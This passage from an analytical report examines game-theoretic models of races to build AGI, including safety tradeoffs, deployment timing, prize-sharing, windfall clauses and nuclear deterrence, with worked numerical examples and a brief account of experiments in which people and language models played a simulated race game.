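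What the teams know can matter as much as how cautious they are. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to two teams with μ = 0.2. At that value, a team gains far more by dropping its precautions than it could from greater ability.

| What teams know | Enmity 1 (R infinite) | Enmity 1/7 (R = 1/6) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 90% | 30% |
| Only their own capability | 93% | 88% |
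| Everyone's capability | 93% | 54% |

Caution lowers the risk a great deal in the first row but hardly at all in the second. A team that knows it is weak expects that it will probably lose. Only the winner's safety matters, so skimping on safety seldom has consequences for a weak team, and even a cautious one skimps a lot. Stronger teams must then lower their own safety to stay ahead.

When teams know everyone's capability, the stronger one can keep just enough safety to make overtaking it unattractive. If the weaker team is cautious, the stronger team needs only a small lead to do this.

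### Experiments with people and language models

Two experiments from 2026 tested how players behave in a simple AI race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

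A winner who had played Unsafe could lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The loser kept their earnings from each round however recklessly they had played. If the players tied, both faced the risk. A player's unsafe choices could never destroy a rival's earnings.

Before the race, participants chose among gambles that measured their attitude to risk. These choices did not significantly predict how often they played Unsafe. Participants also did not play Unsafe significantly less when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%.

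The rival's behaviour was a better predictor. When a player was level with the rival and had just played Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival nearly doubled the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, although the evidence was weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing, so both should be checked in another experiment.

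These results are weak evidence against the theory that caution lowers the risk. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always plays Safe. A player who also always plays Safe gets 59 points for certain. One who plays Unsafe once wins outright and has a 90% chance of getting 110 points. Even someone with square-root utility would take that gamble, so the game may not separate cautious people from bold ones very well. A test of the shared-hazard model would have to let each player's Unsafe choices wipe out both players' earnings.

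In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same two-player game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. GPT-5.4-nano's 54% was close to the human average, but people differed from one another much more than most models differed from run to run.

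Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, in which some prompts described the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. When GPT-5-nano was in the lead, it played Unsafe 6% of the time with the most cautious descriptions, 20% with no description and 63% with the boldest. With no description, GPT-5-nano took more risks in last place than in the lead, but with the boldest descriptions it took fewer.

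This shows that a prompt can make a model act cautiously or boldly, but not that the model weighs the prize against the danger. Pham and colleagues tested whether another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 37% of questions about the current state of the race and 17% of questions that required calculating an expected payoff.

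## Races to deploy first, and what sharing the prize changes

The rivals in the previous section chose how hard to race. When an AGI is nearly ready, each must also decide whether to deploy it now or keep testing and risk letting the other deploy first. A rival who fears catastrophe may still deploy, because waiting would not stop the other from risking one.

### Why a larger catastrophe may not deter

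Tan models two risk-neutral rivals who can each deploy an AGI worth V. Deploying costs the leader I and goes well with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it goes badly, both sides lose D. If it goes well, the follower gets a share S of the value, which Tan expects to be about zero. The expected payoffs are

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

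The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both, so it cancels when a rival compares them. Leading is better than following whenever

V > I / [(1 − 2S)π].

The table shows what this implies if deployment costs 1, has an 80% chance of going well and leaves the follower with nothing.

| Loss to each side from catastrophe | AGI value at which rivals deploy | Value at which the leader expects to gain | Value at which the two sides together expect to gain |
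|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 26.25 | 51.25 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 251.25 | 501.25 |

Between the values in the second and third columns, rivals deploy even though they expect to be worse off than if nobody did. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

Nuclear deterrence differs from Tan's race, in which the follower suffers the catastrophe too. A state that decides not to launch a first strike normally keeps the peace and so avoids the loss, which makes a more destructive war a stronger deterrent.

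The cancellation is exact only if both rivals' systems are equally safe. If a contestant believes its own system is safer, it becomes more eager to deploy first as the potential catastrophe gets larger. Suppose it gives itself an 80% chance of success and its rival 70%, and D is 100. Deploying first then reduces its expected loss by 10, which would justify the cost of 1 even if the AGI had no economic value. Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster could speed up the race by making such contestants more afraid of their rivals' systems. By the same formula, a contestant that thought its rival was more careful would have a stronger reason to hold back.

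One of Tan's remedies is a liability that only the leader bears. The leader would deposit money in advance and forfeit it by deploying without an independent safety certificate. The liability must be 2D to raise the deployment threshold to the level that is best for both sides together, because each side would lose D in a catastrophe. Tan acknowledges that nobody could deposit twice the value of the world, but a smaller deposit would still raise the threshold. With a liability of 20, the rivals in the example would wait until the AGI was worth 6.25 instead of 1.25.

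### When restraint is stable

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two countries each choose between careful and accelerated development. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both bear an expected loss of c. If both make the same choice, they are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the careful country is first with probability x, which is less than one half.

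For example, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 20%. The table shows one country's expected payoffs.

| | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country is careful | 60 | 36 − c |
| Country accelerates | 84 − c | 60 − c |

If the rival is careful, accelerating gains 24 and costs c, so mutual restraint is stable when c is above 24. In general, the condition is

c > (0.5 − x)(A − B).

Abraham and colleagues summarise this as a loss greater than the first-mover advantage, but a smaller loss can be enough. The advantage in the example is 80, and since x cannot be negative, a loss of more than half the advantage is always enough.

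If the rival accelerates, c appears in the country's payoff whether or not it accelerates too, so c cancels, just as D does in Tan's model. Mutual acceleration is therefore also stable, however large the loss. Once c exceeds 24, the countries face a coordination problem: each wants to do whatever the other does, and both prefer mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman (2024) similarly describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

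The two models therefore differ mainly in what each contestant expects its rival to do. Tan treats the rival's deployment as the default, because the race is already under way. Abraham and colleagues allow for a rival that would hold back. Suppose an AGI in Tan's example is worth 10 and D is 100. Deploying then has an expected payoff of −13, which is better than the −20 if the rival deploys but worse than the zero if nobody does. Two rivals who each trusted the other to wait would have no reason to deploy.

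Both models also assume that once one side has created the danger, the other adds no more by joining in. In the previous section's shared-hazard contest, every unit of effort adds danger, so a worse catastrophe does make rivals more careful. Abraham and colleagues mention an extension in which the second country to accelerate also adds danger. In their example, mutual acceleration would stop being stable if this added an expected loss of more than 24. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that including cumulative risks could create conditions for cooperation.

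Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose a lasting strategy while AGI might arrive in any round. Restraint can then be stable even when c is too small to sustain it on its own, provided that careful development earns more before AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round and c is 6, careful development must earn at least 2 more per round than accelerating alone.

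Trust is easier when each side can see what the other is doing. Tan finds that a leader who can verify that its rival is far behind may stop and test its system. But verification can start a final sprint if the lagging side sees it is about to lose everything. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with an agreement to share the prize.

### What concave utility would change

Tan's players are risk neutral, and Abraham and colleagues don't specify how A and B depend on wealth, so we are inferring the effects of concave utility here. If the rival is about to deploy at the same risk and deploying costs nothing, the risk still cancels out under concave utility, and anyone who prefers winning to losing should deploy first. But concave utility narrows the utility gap between first and second place, so a smaller difference in risk is enough to change the decision.

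Suppose the winner's consumption rises a thousandfold and the loser's stays the same. We use the report's earlier utility functions, with the utility of catastrophe set to zero. The second column below gives the highest risk of catastrophe at which a contestant would deploy first if a rival were about to deploy with a 10% risk. The third column gives the added risk of catastrophe above which mutual restraint is stable in the game of Abraham and colleagues, again with x at 20%.

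| Utility | Highest risk accepted to pre-empt a rival | Added risk that makes restraint stable |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 99.9% | 37% |
| Logarithmic | 58% | 18% |
| Bounded (γ = 2) | 23% | 4.4% |

Bounded utility makes restraint much easier to sustain between rivals who trust each other. It helps less once that trust is gone, since even this cautious contestant would accept a 23% risk instead of a 10% one to avoid coming second.

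### How much of the speed comes from the contest

Gan estimates how much the contest for the prize speeds up three labs. In the scenario from the previous section, a common rule would lengthen the labs' timeline from 18 months to 69 and lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 5.8%. If the rule also made every lab devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the probability would fall to 4.1%. Racing labs that devoted 25% to safety would still face a 54% risk, partly because they would also do more research to make AI more capable.

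The labs race faster than the common rule would allow because each wants to beat the others to the prize and each ignores the danger its research creates for the other two. How much of the resulting extra risk is attributed to the contest depends on which of these causes Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which eliminates 91% of the extra risk. If Gan first makes each lab take full account of the danger, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then eliminates only the remaining 39% of the extra risk. Averaging the two orders attributes 65% to the contest. The order matters because a lab that ignores most of the danger responds more strongly to any reason to hurry.

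These figures come from an illustrative calibration and change in a less dangerous scenario. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the contest explains 44% of the gap on average.

The payoffs are also linear in the prize. If a lab survives, its payoff is its existing value plus the value of the prize multiplied by its chance of winning, so Gan's labs compete as hard for the second half of the prize as for the first. With square-root utility, as in the previous section, the prize ratio (R) would fall from 3 to 1 and the risk to 49%. Sharing can have the same effect with linear utility. If the labs agreed to divide half the prize equally and compete only for the rest, R would also fall to 1.

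In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and outside audits but does not limit their speed. Gan concludes that the accord could lower the risk through better safety work but would not slow the race.

### Competing for a share instead of the whole prize

Sharing reduces the danger much more when utility is concave. To see why, return to the two-rival shared-hazard contest, but suppose each rival's share of total effort determines its share of the prize instead of its chance of winning all of it. If the whole prize would multiply one rival's consumption by M, a rival with share s consumes

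c = 1 + (M − 1)s

times today's level. With two identical rivals, the equilibrium hazard is

kX = (M − 1) × u′(c) / [2u(c)], where c = (M + 1)/2.

With linear utility, sharing the prize leaves the risk of catastrophe the same as in the winner-takes-all contest, because half the prize for certain is worth as much as an even chance of all of it. A thousandfold prize still leads to a 63% risk. The table shows the risks with the other two utility functions.

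| Prize multiplies consumption by | Logarithmic, one winner | Logarithmic, shared | Bounded, one winner | Bounded, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.3% | 5.1% | 3.9% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 15% | 10% | 6.7% | 2.2% |
| 1,000 | 31% | 7.8% | 7.4% | 0.03% |

With a thousandfold prize and bounded utility, sharing cuts the risk from 7.4% to about 0.03%. Each rival that shares already expects to be about 500 times as rich as today, so it has little reason to risk death for a slightly larger share. Raising its share from 50% to 51% would add only 0.00004 to its utility, compared with 0.01 for the same increase in its chance of winning everything.

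This result holds only when there are few rivals. With ten, sharing lowers the risk from 14% to 1.3%, but with a hundred it raises the risk from 15% to 69%. A hundredth of the prize would multiply consumption by 11, and a risk-averse person values that far more than a 1% chance of the whole prize, so they would work much harder for it. With many rivals, it would be safer to divide the prize equally, regardless of effort.

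The danger also has to be the main drawback of effort. *Risky Rents* (Guigou, Lovat and Treich, 2016) studies contests in which rivals spend money to win a larger share of a prize, as companies do when they lobby for free pollution permits. If the size of the prize is certain, risk aversion has no effect on spending. Each rival knows how much an extra dollar of spending will bring in, so it spends until that return falls to a dollar, whatever the shape of its utility function.

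Sharing can therefore increase spending while making a race safer. In an earlier example, two rivals with γ = 2 and $650 billion each spent $150 billion each to win a prize of $1,000 billion. If they competed for shares instead, each would spend $250 billion, as much as a risk-neutral rival would. Guigou and colleagues find that risk aversion again reduces spending if the size of the prize is uncertain. If it is equally likely to be $500 billion or $1,500 billion, each rival would spend about $189 billion.

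### How much the winner must give up

A fixed payment to the loser is simpler than dividing the prize according to effort. The next table shows the earlier two-rival race, with one winner and a thousandfold prize, but now the winner must pay part of the prize to the loser.

| Part of the prize paid to the loser | Linear | Logarithmic | Bounded (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 31% | 7.4% |
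| 1% | 62% | 19% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 55% | 8.9% | 0.06% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Giving the loser 1% of the prize removes more than nine tenths of the risk if utility is bounded, because that share makes the loser 11 times as rich as today. It has almost no effect if utility is linear.

Tan's condition for sharing is so demanding because the payoffs are linear. To close the suicide region, the follower's share must be at least

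S* = (1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D].

With an 80% chance of success, a cost of 1 and a loss of 100, S* is 48.8%. A share of 25% raises the prize value at which rivals deploy from 1.25 to only 2.5, far below the 51.25 that would be best for both together. As the catastrophe gets worse, S* approaches an equal split.

### Windfall clauses

*The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes that AI companies commit, before anyone knows who will win, to donate a large part of any profits too big to earn without a transformative breakthrough in AI. The money would go to humanity broadly, not to the losing companies, so its effect on the race depends on how much the losers value what the money pays for.

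*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge to give part of the winnings to good causes to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which firms can gain speed by skimping on safety. The pledge reduces the difference between winning and losing. Suppose firms consider a rival's victory 50% as bad as disaster and giving the winnings to good causes 30% as bad. Suppose also that, without a pledge, the leader's advantage in capability would lead it to choose a safety level of 40%. By the paper's formulas, pledging 68% of the winnings makes the leader choose complete safety. Its expected utility rises from 0.4 to about 0.8, so the pledge benefits the winner as well.

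They find that firms have more reason to join the clause when the race is more dangerous, because making it safer is then worth more to them. The clause would take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no firm can wait for its rivals to make the sacrifice.

Bova and colleagues assume that a firm's utility is linear in the share of the winnings it keeps. If utility is concave instead, pledges to share the winnings should be even more attractive. Under Jones's bounded utility function, someone whose consumption would rise a thousandfold could give away nine tenths of that higher consumption and lose less than 1% of the gain in utility.

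### Keeping the promise

Bova and colleagues argue that firms would stay committed to the clause as they learned who was ahead, because they would prefer it to a more dangerous race. But this reason no longer applies once the winner has safely built its AI. In the example above, the winner gets a utility of 0.8 by keeping the pledge and would get 1 by breaking it. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might even become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

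In a 2020 critique, later posted online as *jan leike on the windfall clause*, the AI researcher Jan Leike pointed out that a company making $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the clause. This assumes that the company values money roughly linearly. A person with Jones's bounded utility who had promised nine tenths of a thousandfold prize would accept only about a 0.13% risk of death to keep it all. Because their utility flattens as wealth grows, they give up little by making the promise and so have little reason to break it. But a company that answers to shareholders may behave much more like Leike's example, and the people in charge may want the money for influence rather than consumption.

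Sharing earlier would make everyone depend less on the winner's promise. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, objects in *Predistribution over Redistribution* that the windfall clause acts only after wealth is extremely concentrated. Labs could also share knowledge during the race. Gan finds that if every lab immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real labs would probably publish late and keep some findings secret, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

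### Dividing power

Two governments can split the revenue from AGI in any proportion, and a winner could share a cure for ageing without giving up its own longer life. Power over rivals is harder to share, because two governments cannot both have a decisive military advantage over each other. If the winner has that advantage, the loser also has no way to enforce its share of anything else.

It is uncertain whether AGI would give anyone that much power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the winner would not obviously gain a decisive strategic advantage. The political scientist James Fearon goes further in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He thinks AGI will not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons or block a nuclear attack, because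 the defender can use decoys, move weapons unpredictably and disconnect its systems from networks, and the attacker cannot test its plan under real conditions.

If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state that loses the race would keep its independence without relying on the winner's promise, so its leaders could treat second place as disappointing but not disastrous. This protection would not extend to states without nuclear weapons or to companies. It also works only if leaders believe in it. Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that fear of a disarming strike could provoke a preventive attack even if no such strike is possible.
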